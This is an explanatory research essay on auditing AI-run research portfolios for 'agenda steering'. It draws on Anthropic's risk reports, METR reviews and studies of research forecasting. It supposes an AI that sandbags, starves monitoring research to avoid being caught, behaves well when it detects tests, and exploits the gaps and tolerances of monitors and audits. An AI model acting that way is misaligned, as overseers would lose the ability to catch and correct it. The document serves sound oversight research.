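# Detecting Agenda Steering by Auditing an Automated R&amp;D Portfolio

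## What a portfolio audit looks for

AI systems now do much of the work in some research organisations and have begun to influence what those organisations study. An automated R&D portfolio is the set of research projects that AI systems propose, select or carry out for an organisation, together with the effort given to each. Projects that pursue the same technology or question form a branch, and a branch's allocation is its share of the projects, computing power ("compute"), money or staff time. An AI with its own goals could shift the allocation toward them and away from the goals of the people it works for. This is called agenda steering. A portfolio audit looks for steering in the pattern of choices across many projects, whereas an ordinary review checks one experiment at a time.

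Anthropic has disclosed that by August 2026 its Claude models were writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic judged that AI help made its internal AI research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It treats a doubling of the pace of progress, caused by automation, as an early warning of much faster change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, had access to extensive non-public data from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed that threshold.

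There is less public evidence on how well AI decides what to study than on how well it writes code. Anthropic's CoBench test measures how often a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. Other fields are further behind. One person Anthropic interviewed about robotics estimated a 10% speed-up there, and physical bottlenecks still hold back biotechnology. A portfolio that an AI chooses and runs entirely by itself is therefore still an extrapolation, though perhaps a modest one, from what Anthropic has disclosed.

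### A thousand sound projects

Imagine an AI developer that has handed its research to an AI, which manages 1,000 projects a quarter in ten branches. One branch builds monitoring tools, which watch AI systems for misbehaviour. The others work on areas such as chips and training methods. Suppose an equally capable AI with no goals of its own would have put 100 projects into each branch. The developer's AI instead puts 70 into monitoring and spreads the other 30 over the remaining nine branches, which get 103 or 104 each.

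Someone who reviews the projects one by one will probably see nothing wrong. All 1,000 projects, including the 70 on monitoring, can be well designed and honestly reported. As many as 970 may be what the harmless AI would have chosen, and each of the 30 that differ can have a respectable reason, such as a promising pilot result or a cluster of machines that was free that week. If the gap persists, monitoring is 120 projects short after a year. The AI could also make a cut of the same size by keeping 100 monitoring projects and giving each one 70% of the usual compute, which an auditor who only counted projects would miss.

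A falsified experiment is easier to prove than agenda steering. Suppose the AI ran all 100 monitoring projects and faked the result of one. A colleague who repeated the experiment would get a different answer, and the raw logs might not match the write-up. One such discovery is enough to act on. In the steered portfolio, repeating the 70 honest projects would reveal nothing wrong, because their results are true. The damage comes from the 30 projects that nobody ran, which left no logs. To make a case, the auditor needs an estimate of what the AI would have done without the goal.

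### Why an AI might favour or delay a technology

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), its first comprehensive risk assessment, describes a motive an AI might have to deliberately do badly at some tasks: doing well could later lead to its own disempowerment. Building monitoring tools is one such task, because better monitoring makes an AI with divergent goals easier to catch, and so easier to retrain or withdraw. That gives the AI a reason to delay the tools almost regardless of what its goals are.

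The same AI might steer the portfolio so that technologies it expected to use were built first. Anthropic's August report, which Mowshowitz quotes, similarly warns that models that develop dangerous goals while heavily automating R&D could do unbounded harm through new technology and their access to it.

A branch of the portfolio could also fall behind without a plan. Mowshowitz distinguishes conscious underperformance from underperformance caused by a lack of motivation, and thinks the second clearly exists to some degree already. A model that tries a little less hard at one kind of work could set a branch back just as far without intending to. Whether that counts as steering depends on how broadly one defines a goal.

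### "Diffuse sandbagging" in Anthropic's risk reports

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. Anthropic's February report listed eight pathways by which a model's sabotage could raise the risk of a later catastrophe, and the first was "diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D". It had also been the first of nine pathways in the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025, and Anthropic kept it as Pathway 1 in its April 2026 risk update for the model Mythos Preview.

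Anthropic's examples are buggy code, fake data, needlessly inefficient code, needlessly slow experiments, false conclusions, and proposing and pursuing unpromising paths. The last is close to agenda steering, and slow experiments can also use up a branch's allocation. Checks on individual pieces of work may catch the rest. But an AI that does excellent work in the branches it favours and proposes less in the others may be steering without underperforming at any task it takes on.

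Anthropic classed the pathway as high in frequency and low in complexity. Any single act could be as simple as taking an easy opportunity to appear incompetent. To do catastrophic damage, the model would have to do this very often while keeping its performance close enough to its record in other fields that nobody investigated. Targeted sabotage of a few experiments takes fewer but harder acts, because the model must find an experiment that matters and tamper with it undetected.

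Four things made this outcome less likely with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February. Anthropic rated one of them strong and the other three weak. The strong one was its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of the model's goals, which suggested that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to act often on goals of the relevant kind.

One protection was that people still took part in every critical piece of the research. Anthropic therefore thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. That bound is loose, because if every monitoring project in the example took four times as long and the branch got no extra staff time, it would finish 25 projects instead of 100. Anthropic also expected this protection to weaken as it automated more safety research.

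Anthropic also thought that a model which sandbagged regularly would fairly likely mention it in its written reasoning often enough for monitoring to catch it. The exception is sandbagging that takes no thought because the motive and method are both obvious from the context. Passing over a project may well be an example, since it requires no scheme and no code. In discussing targeted sabotage, Anthropic said it expected monitoring to be less effective for interpreting results and for suggesting hypotheses, which is where a research agenda starts.

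The last weak protection came from training. Anthropic trains its models by rewarding success on varied coding and machine-learning tasks whose results it can check, which discourages sandbagging on those tasks and probably, to some extent, on similar safety work. Scores on safety-related tests had also improved from model to model much as scores on other tests had. But that comparison covers only assigned tasks, so it doesn't show which tasks a model would choose.

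Anthropic considered something close to a portfolio audit but declined to rely on it. It wrote that research areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure that it was not confident it could detect sandbagging from worse performance in particular areas.

METR examined a standalone version of this argument with nearly the same text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, and mostly agreed that diffuse sandbagging contributed little to it. But it found at least one "significant issue" in the reasoning about diffuse sandbagging, its term for a problem that leaves real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion.

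METR's wider objections concern the one protection that Anthropic called strong. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and METR thought this might have weakened the alignment assessment. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a possible test could pass the assessment and still make skewed choices in ordinary work. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals, and that the main evidence for a ceiling on the model's autonomous abilities was a small staff survey. METR was somewhat reassured by the weeks that Opus 4.6 had spent in public use without a major incident, but this is weak evidence against agenda steering, because a gradual skew in a portfolio need not cause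 an incident.

### What changed in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic has since said that it raised the estimate because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations were disclosed, and did not give sandbagging as the reason.

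The treatment of sandbagging did change. For most reversible threats, Anthropic now argues that a misaligned model would have to try several times, that many of the attempts would fall where monitors look, and that staff would notice at least one and step in. Anthropic explicitly leaves diffuse sandbagging out of this argument and makes a separate claim about it, that catastrophic harm from it "is likely to be mitigated". The case for that claim fits on one page, while the first argument runs to about six. Anthropic holds that sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people may well catch it.

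Leaving it out makes sense because the chain depends on a single attempt being recognisable as one. A security backdoor is damning once somebody finds it, but a decision to start one more chip project and one fewer monitoring project is not. Mowshowitz accepts that conscious sandbagging would probably come to light over time and that the effects are unlikely to be a serious problem yet. He doubts that the same is true of unmotivated sandbagging, and calls the argument overconfident.

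He also points out that Anthropic's monitors skip any step in which the model doesn't use a tool, such as one for running code or editing files. They would presumably miss planning and persuasion in such steps, and might miss a recommendation about what to study next. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them. A portfolio auditor would need logs like these, although their stated purpose is to find security threats, suspicious insiders and improper training.

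Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's later review drew on much more data, but it was about how fast AI is accelerating research.

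### Four ways to look, and what can mislead them

An auditor who wants to find the missing 30 projects has four main options. The auditor can forecast the allocation before the AI chooses, then compare the forecast with the AI's choice. In a cross-check, the auditor gives the same research choice to separately trained AI systems and compares their answers, hoping that the systems do not all share the same hidden goal. People can also set an agenda themselves, and the auditor can measure how far the AI's work strays from it. Finally, the auditor can follow each branch over time and look for a stall, which is a run of failed, abandoned or inconclusive projects.

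All of these are difficult because they depend on the benign baseline, the allocation that an equally capable AI without divergent goals would have produced. The example assumes a baseline of 100 projects, but a real auditor has to estimate it, and the audit's conclusion depends on that estimate. If progress on monitoring had become so hard that a harmless AI would have started only 72 projects, then 70 is not a concern.

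An innocent skew is a departure from the expected allocation that isn't caused by a divergent goal. AI systems and people choose research differently, so a gap between their choices proves little by itself. The AI's training data may have included few papers on monitoring, or the AI may be bad at that kind of work. It may also know something the auditor does not, such as that last quarter's pilots went badly. This last cause is harder for an auditor to deal with, because better information is one of the reasons to let an AI choose research. An organisation that treated every surprise as proof of a divergent goal would lose that benefit.

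The reliability of an accusation depends on the audit's false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags, and on the base rate, which is the share of audited cases in which steering is present. If steering is rare, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most accusations fall on innocent systems. Researchers often summarise how well an audit separates guilty from innocent cases by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random guilty case a higher suspicion score than a random innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

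A direct test would give auditors many whole portfolios, some with planted steering, and ask them to identify which had been steered. No well-known study has done this, so the evidence for all four methods is indirect. It comes from experiments and records that each reproduce only part of the auditor's problem.

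## Forecasting tests of expected research allocation

The auditor cannot observe the benign baseline, but can try to forecast it before the AI chooses its projects.

### Making and sealing the forecast

The auditor first defines the branches by writing down what counts as a monitoring project or a chip project and how to classify doubtful cases. Drawing these boundaries later can create a gap or hide one. If 20 projects on logging software could count as either monitoring or infrastructure, their classification alone changes monitoring's share of a 1,000-project portfolio by two percentage points.

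Sorting errors also happen by accident. Klavans and Boyack (2017), in *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence*, used text matching to assign 314,000 US research grants to topics, and estimated that at least a quarter of the assignments were inaccurate. The matching assigned about $12 million of US funding to one tiny topic with no American authors, apparently because its few articles shared phrases such as "clinical trial" with many grant applications. If an auditor's software missed a quarter of the monitoring projects and added none by mistake, a true share of 12% would appear as 9%.

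Next, the auditor forecasts a share for each branch, drawing on past allocations, budgets, published trends and staff opinions. Each share needs an error estimate. The best way to get one is to make the same kind of forecast for earlier quarters, using only what people knew at the time, and measure how far off those forecasts were. Projects, compute and staff time need separate forecasts.

The auditor then seals the forecast by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed a single digit. This stops the auditor from adjusting the forecast after seeing the result. It also lets the auditor commit to a number without revealing it, which matters because an AI that knew both the forecast and the tolerance could take exactly as much as the tolerance allowed. The auditor should add a long random string to the file before fingerprinting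 it, because otherwise the AI could fingerprint every percentage from 0% to 100% and look for the match. The file must also stay off any machine the AI can read, which may be hard to arrange where the AI writes most of the software.

Once the AI has chosen its allocation, the auditor opens the sealed forecast and compares the predicted shares with the actual ones. The sealed file should also include the rule for how large a gap counts.

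### How large a gap has to be

The comparison takes the gap between the observed share and the forecast share, and divides it by the combined uncertainty of the sample and the forecast:

z = (observed share − forecast share) / √(sampling error² + forecast error²)

Sampling error is the random variation expected even when the forecast is exactly right, just as 1,000 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 500 heads. For a forecast share p and n projects, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Forecast error is the typical size of the forecaster's misses. Auditors conventionally flag any z above 1.96 or below −1.96, which these two kinds of error alone produce 5% of the time.

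Suppose the auditor forecasts that 12% of 1,000 projects will be on monitoring, but the AI allocates 7%, or 70 projects instead of 120. The sampling error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000), or about 1 point. If the forecast had no error, z would be about −4.9, and chance would almost never produce such a gap. But if the forecaster typically misses by 3 points, the combined uncertainty is √(1.03² + 3²), or about 3.2 points, and z is only −1.6. A harmless portfolio would show a gap at least this wide about 11% of the time.

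A larger portfolio barely improves detection, because adding projects reduces only the sampling error. The table shows the smallest shift in a 12% branch that the auditor would catch 80% of the time (80% power) while flagging 5% of harmless portfolios. That shift is about 2.8 times the combined uncertainty, because it takes 1.96 to reach the threshold and another 0.84 to exceed it 80% of the time.

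| Projects | No forecast error | Forecast error of 1 point | Forecast error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 4.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 2.9 points | 8.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 2.8 points | 8.4 points |

With 1,000 projects and a forecast error of 3 points, the AI would have to cut monitoring by about 9 points, from 12% to 3%, for the auditor to detect the cut reliably. The auditor would miss a real cut of 5 points about two times in three. The smaller cut in the earlier example, from 100 monitoring projects to 70, would give a z of about −1. Detecting that cut reliably would require a typical forecast error of only half a point.

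These figures overstate the test's precision because they are calculated as if each project were a separate choice. An AI that likes an idea may start ten projects on it at once. If all the projects came in batches of ten, the portfolio would contain only 100 independent choices, and the sampling error on a 12% branch would rise from 1 point to more than 3.

If the forecaster's errors are independent from quarter to quarter, repeating the audit and averaging over a year halves the typical error and lowers the smallest detectable shift from 9 points to about 4.4. But a forecaster who doesn't know that monitoring has become harder will miss in the same direction every quarter, and averaging won't reduce that error. Checking every branch every quarter also creates more chances for a false alarm.

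### How predictable research directions are

The 3 points are an assumption. No well-known study has measured how accurately people can forecast an AI-run portfolio, so the nearest evidence comes from grants and published papers.

In an early attempt to forecast research effort in fine detail, Klavans and Boyack used citations to sort 58 million documents into 91,726 topics and gave each topic a "prominence" score. Recent citations made up about half of the score, views in the Scopus publication database 39%, and the citation rates of the journals 11%. They tested whether prominence in 2010 predicted how much US agencies would spend on each topic in 2011–2013. Prominence alone explained 37% of the variation in funding (on a logarithmic scale). Past funding alone explained 70%, and adding prominence raised this to only 71%.

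Past funding was such a strong predictor partly because many grants ran through both periods. Klavans and Boyack acknowledged that they had not established whether prominence predicts *changes* in funding.

An allocation is predictable largely because it resembles the previous one. This is a problem for an audit if the AI also ran last quarter's portfolio, because a forecast based on that quarter includes any steering in its baseline. An AI that cut monitoring's share by one percentage point each quarter would always stay close to such a forecast. The auditor could instead start from the last allocation that people chose, but that allocation becomes a worse guide every quarter.

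Changes are much harder to predict. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted recent AI papers into 202 topics and tested how well simple methods could predict the change in each topic's share from one year to the next. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that predicts the true average change for every topic. The best method scored 0.17, so its typical error was only about 9% smaller than that of the average-change forecast.

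A method based on citations better predicted which topics would grow relative to the others, with a correlation of 0.61 between predicted and actual changes, but it badly misjudged the size of those changes (R² = −2.37). An audit needs accurate sizes too, because the z-score depends on the size of the expected share. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on this task, so more sophisticated ones may do better.

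Research fields can also change abruptly without any AI steering them. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model", compared with 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from under 4% to about 19% in three years. A forecaster who extrapolated from 2022 would have underestimated the 2025 share by about 15 percentage points.

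Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether such jumps can be predicted. They set four criteria using data from 2017–2021: a topic had to be new, fast-growing, present at three or more of the conferences, and neither tiny nor already large. They applied the criteria to 223 topics in 2022 and checked which ones at least tripled their yearly papers by 2025. Of the 71 topics that met the criteria, 19 (27%) tripled, twice the 13.5% rate among all the topics. The criteria missed 11 of the 30 topics that tripled, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), which grew 4.4-fold. If a harmless AI had moved heavily into interpretability in 2023, an auditor who relied on these criteria would not have expected it.

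A forecaster can miss less often by being vague. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave AI models the earlier literature on 52 machine-learning topics and asked for up to five research ideas that would soon appear in papers. A separate AI model then judged whether papers from the following months matched the ideas. It found matches for 20.5% of the most specific ideas and 40.6% of the broadest. Differences between the models and topics may explain some of this gap, but forecasters still have an incentive to be vague. A forecast that the AI will "do some safety research" would nearly always come true, so it would not be a useful test.

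### Sealed bets on biomedical topics

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) addresses several of these problems with a protocol for testing tools meant to spot research topics before they take off. Before anyone can know the outcome, each bet fixes the date, the list of candidate topics, the rule for judging them, and the method for calculating what chance would achieve. The tool then names 20 topics. Three years later, a topic is a "champion" if its yearly number of papers has at least tripled and reached 100, and a "failure" if the number has fallen by at least 30%.

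Gracia applied the protocol to his own company's tool, which searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for rising topics. The tool had 20 topic slots for each year from 2017 to 2022, or 120 in total.

| How the 120 slots were filled | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tracked topics | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| At random from the tool's own candidates | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| By the tool | 85 | 3 |

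The tool looks about 47 times better than picking at random from all topics, but only about three times better than picking at random from its own shortlist. Gracia treats the second comparison as the fair one because it separates the tool's final choices from the selection of the shortlist.

A portfolio auditor could make a similar comparison by asking how much monitoring work a random draw from the feasible projects would contain. But if the AI writes the list of feasible projects, it can steer by proposing less monitoring work. An AI that put only 70 monitoring projects on a list of 1,000, and then chose from the list at random, would pass this test.

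The 85 champions are weaker evidence than they look, because the results are retrospective and Gracia developed the tool knowing the outcomes. On an earlier version of the benchmark, picking the best combination of methods after seeing the scores gave 88 champions, while the same procedure run blind gave 82. One revision passed its validation only because the program had read data from later years. To test whether a long search for good methods could have produced the result by luck, Gracia shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times and kept the best method each time. The best method never found more than 47 champions, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain all 85.

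Outsiders cannot rebuild the tool, because Gracia has not disclosed how it works or how it selects its candidates. He also has a financial interest in the company that sells the tool's lists. The real test is six sealed bets, whose digital fingerprints Gracia has timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain. Five will come due in early 2029 and the other in early 2030. Only the last two bets use exactly the program that produced the 85 champions, and he sealed one of them 15 months after the start of the period it is supposed to forecast. He has promised to publish the result as a failure if the lists don't beat chance.

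Gracia also compared the tool with eight research funders, including the US National Institutes of Health and Wellcome, a British charity. For each funder, he took up to 20 candidate topics a year that its grants named most often. Between 20.8% and 35.8% of these became champions, compared with 22.3% by chance and 70.8% for the tool. The funders did not necessarily choose badly, because they are not trying to pick the topics with the fastest-growing literature. The matching also relied on exact topic names, so it missed grants that described a topic in other words. Still, the comparison shows that a deliberate agenda can look close to random when measured against a goal the funder does not have. An auditor who judged monitoring research by its growth could likewise mistake deliberate choices for random ones.

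### A random benchmark from venture capital

Investors face a similar problem when they try to tell skill from luck. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, studied 8,249 investors and 26,522 startups. They replaced each investor's deals with random deals from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured success as the amount a startup raised in its next funding round divided by the amount it raised in the current one, or zero if it raised nothing within three years.

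The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to achieve very high returns. Slightly fewer of them ended with nothing, a difference of about 2%. Knicker and colleagues also calculated a z-score for each rank, comparing the best investor's result, for example, with the best result expected among thousands of random portfolios. The top investors generally did slightly worse than that. The study lacks company valuations and the size of each stake, and it can't account for some investors having access to better deals, so it doesn't prove that individual investors have no skill.

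An auditor who copied the method unchanged would miss agenda steering. Each random portfolio keeps the investor's mix of industries and varies only the companies within it, so the auditor would compare an AI that had halved its monitoring work with random portfolios that had equally little monitoring. The method is better suited to the narrower question of whether the AI picks worse monitoring projects than a random draw would. To test the mix itself, the auditor has to let it vary, which requires a probability for each branch. Those probabilities are the benign baseline, which the auditor still has to forecast.

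The study also suggests that auditors shouldn't rely on a portfolio's overall success. When a few projects account for most of the value, a steered portfolio with one lucky success could look better than a harmless portfolio with none.

### One gap with several explanations

Suppose the forecaster has an excellent record and the gap is too large to be bad luck. The auditor still doesn't know what caused it. Leaving out sorting mistakes, the gap is a sum:

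observed share − forecast share = steering + uneven ability + knowledge the forecaster lacked + other forecast error + sampling error

The audit measures only the total, and steering, uneven ability and new knowledge could each explain a count of 70 monitoring projects equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem because more data of the same kind cannot separate the causes.

The benign baseline describes an equally capable AI, so in principle it already accounts for ability and knowledge. But the forecaster has mostly data on people's past choices.

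*PrimeScientist* (2026) describes AI agents that redistribute their effort among research directions as experimental results come in, weighing untested directions against ones that have already done well. An auditor who sealed a forecast in January can't have included what such a system learned in February, so the system may move further from the forecast when it works better.

Even a large gap can have an ordinary explanation that the numbers don't show. Klavans and Boyack found highly prominent topics with no funding in their US grant data, including corrosion inhibitors for steel and the properties of olive extracts. They concluded that these topics were not American priorities. The United States, for instance, is not a major producer of olive oil. Someone who saw only the prominence scores and the funding might have suspected neglect.

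The auditor can try to separate the causes by giving a second forecaster everything the AI had seen when it chose, including last week's results. If the new forecast for monitoring is 7.5%, the AI's extra knowledge explains nearly all of the gap. But the AI may have produced those results itself, and an AI that wanted to delay monitoring could have run weak pilot studies. The auditor can also assign the AI some monitoring projects to see whether it is bad at them, but a sandbagging AI would do badly too.

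The direction of the gap also helps a little in identifying steering. An AI with divergent goals has a particular reason to cut monitoring, while ignorance or luck could shrink any branch. If the auditor names monitoring in the sealed file and tests only for a cut, the smallest detectable shift falls from about 9 points to 8. A detected cut could still have an innocent cause, because the AI might happen to be worst at the work it has a motive to avoid.

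### Asking the AI for reasons and predictions

If an AI claims to know something the forecaster didn't, the auditor can test the claim by asking for a prediction. The AI might write that monitoring tools have nearly stopped improving, and predict that ten more projects would raise the share of misbehaviour they catch by less than one percentage point. The auditor seals the prediction, picks ten of the rejected projects at random, and has people or a different AI run them. If the share then rises by eight points, the AI's stated reason was wrong.

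This helps with the identification problem because it turns private knowledge into something other people can check. It also produces evidence about the projects the AI didn't run, which the count of projects can't provide. However, the organisation has to pay for work that may well be as unpromising as the AI expected.

A failed prediction is weak evidence of a divergent goal because honest AI systems also forecast badly. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines. GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from a list 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model scored above 53%, which is worse than the 57% from always answering "no". The models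 were also substantially overconfident. Newer models may forecast better, and an AI may find its own next experiment easier to predict than other people's discoveries.

Such predictions may be weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless AI's predictions come true 50% of the time and those of an AI making excuses come true 40% of the time. The AI making excuses is then only 1.2 times as likely (0.6 / 0.5) to get a given prediction wrong. If four out of ten predictions come true, that record is still only about 1.2 times as likely from the AI making excuses, because the four successes offset most of the six failures. Predictions are much more useful if a harmless AI is usually right, so the auditor should first measure how well the AI predicts results in branches where it has no apparent motive to mislead.

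The predictions also need to be precise. Li and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which eight people judged whether papers matched forecast research ideas, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (0.135 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Predicting that the tools will reach a specific number leaves less room for disagreement.

A successful prediction doesn't rule out steering either. Even if the pilots went badly, the AI may have intended to cut monitoring anyway. With 1,000 projects to choose from, it can usually find a true reason for a choice made on other grounds. The auditor can make this harder by demanding reasons and predictions for every branch, including the ones that grew. If monitoring lost projects after two poor pilots while chips gained projects after two equally poor ones, the AI has to explain the difference, regardless of the original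 forecast.

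## Comparisons of AI and human research choices

The auditor could ask human researchers to make the same choice and use their answer as the benign baseline, instead of forecasting the AI's allocation. The researchers can read last week's results before they choose, so they have some information that a forecaster lacks. But the method works only if a harmless AI would choose roughly as people do. Several teams compared AI and human choices in 2026 and found large differences, in models with no known research agenda of their own.

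### Measuring the distance between two allocations

A z-score compares one branch at a time. To compare whole portfolios, researchers often use total variation distance (TVD). If P and Q are the shares that two portfolios give to each branch, then:

TVD = ½ × the sum of |P − Q| over all branches

Total variation distance (TVD) is the fraction of one portfolio that would have to move to other branches to match the other portfolio. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the earlier example, the steering AI gives monitoring 7% of its 1,000 projects instead of 10%, and each of the other nine branches about 10.33%. Monitoring is 3 percentage points too low and the other nine branches are together 3 points too high, so TVD is ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03, or the 30 projects missing from monitoring.

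Normalised entropy describes how evenly a single portfolio is spread. For k branches with shares p, it is:

H = −(the sum of p × log p) / log k

The entropy score equals 1 when every branch gets the same share and 0 when one branch gets everything. The harmless portfolio scores 1 and the steered one scores 0.998. The steered score would be the same if the AI had cut chips instead of monitoring, so entropy is useful for noticing that research has narrowed, but not for finding a small cut to a particular branch.

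Chance alone also makes TVD positive. If a harmless AI picked each of the 1,000 projects independently, with a 10% chance for each branch, the average TVD from its own baseline would be about 0.04, which is more than the TVD caused by steering in the example. An auditor who suspects a cut to monitoring should therefore name that branch in advance and test it directly. TVD is better for detecting large differences across many categories, and the differences between people and AI models are large.

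### Ideas from the same prior papers

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared 11,683 human ideas with AI ideas that started from the same literature. The human ideas came from papers at three machine-learning conferences and in the multidisciplinary journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, an AI model extracted the central idea and identified the earlier works that led most directly to it, about six on average. Chen and colleagues then gave the titles and abstracts of those works to other models and asked each for one new idea. The main comparison includes nine model settings, from the small open model Qwen3-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

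GPT-5.4-mini, also one of the nine settings, sorted each idea's motivation into one of seven categories and its method into one of seven others. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150, and their chance-corrected agreement with the model was high (0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods).

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivations that connect separate lines of work ("bridging") | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
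| Methods that mainly combine or unify existing work | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy of motivations | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Normalised entropy of methods | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |
| TVD from people, motivations | – | 0.35–0.52 |
| TVD from people, methods | – | 0.21–0.39 |

Even for the closest model, more than a third of the ideas would need a different motivation to match the human ideas. For two of the models, Chen and colleagues reduced every idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the human ones. People were about ten times as likely as the models to "replace" something, such as one faulty component of an existing method.

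The gap remained after several changes to the experiment. A more neutral prompt moved Qwen3-8B slightly closer to people and DeepSeek-V4-Flash slightly further away. Using summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts moved both models further away.

Some of the gap may still come from the design of the comparison. The human ideas are ones that were published, and their authors may have discarded many bridging ideas first, while each model had to submit its only attempt. Listing six papers also encourages a model to connect them, and the reworded prompt still contains the list. An auditor who used published papers as the baseline would have the same selection problem, because an AI's portfolio includes projects that people would have dropped before publication.

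The categories describe the kind of idea a model has, and the six earlier papers largely determine the idea's subject. The study therefore does not directly estimate how a model would divide 1,000 projects between monitoring and chips.

### Proposals compared with the next year's papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models more freedom. They collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four research areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (AI models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. AI agents searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with about 11,600 papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

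They measured agreement in two ways. One of them, citation matching, divides the number of sources that two documents share by the number that either one cites. If a proposal cites 20 papers and a human paper cites 30, with 10 in common, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. Each proposal gets the overlap with its closest human paper, and each human paper gets the overlap with its closest proposal. The final score combines the average for proposals with the average for human papers, and is high only when both are high. If all the proposals resembled human papers from one small part of the field, the first average would be high and the second low.

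To match ideas, a model summarises each document in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and records which parts match. The score is the share of the human papers' parts that at least one proposal matched, with extra weight for parts that rarely match.

Zhong and colleagues also scored the human papers against one another to find out how much agreement is normal. Idea-matching scores were low, between 10.5% and 13.9%, because researchers seldom duplicate each other's papers. The AI agents averaged about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, which is an absolute idea-matching score of only about 2%. The AI populations of 300 proposals were smaller than the sets of human papers, which gave them fewer chances to match. But when Zhong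 and colleagues enlarged some of these populations up to 17-fold, to the same size as the human sets, the scores levelled off well below the human level.

The most relevant result for an auditor comes from Zhong and colleagues' smaller analysis of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research. They labelled each document by task and method, and compared equal numbers of proposals and human papers. The human papers covered 200 tasks, while agents that chose their own subject covered 36. Other agents could consult a list of the area's most common tasks and how crowded each one was, but they covered only 39. If the tasks were branches of a portfolio, this model would have left most of them empty, with no known motive for doing so.

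Coverage rose to 192 tasks when each agent received an assigned topic and could read the others' earlier proposals. These agents covered nearly all of the tasks and nearly all of the methods in the human papers, but only about half of the task-method combinations. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can reach the directions a research community pursues but tend to miss its concrete approaches. However, the researchers assigned topics in proportion to their frequency in the human literature, so people had effectively set much of the allocation.

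The five-part summaries give a finer comparison. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research, with assigned topics but no access to other agents' work:

| Part of the idea | Human papers matched by other human papers | Human papers matched by AI proposals | AI as a share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 3.4% | 18% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 4.8% | 12% |
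| Approach | 4.5% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.1% | 3% |

The agents fell further behind humans as the parts became more concrete, and they missed most of the specific problems. Another model, Llama 4 Scout, stayed at roughly a third of the human level on every part. The conclusion about directions and approaches is therefore more convincing for broad subjects than for particular problems, and for some models than for others.

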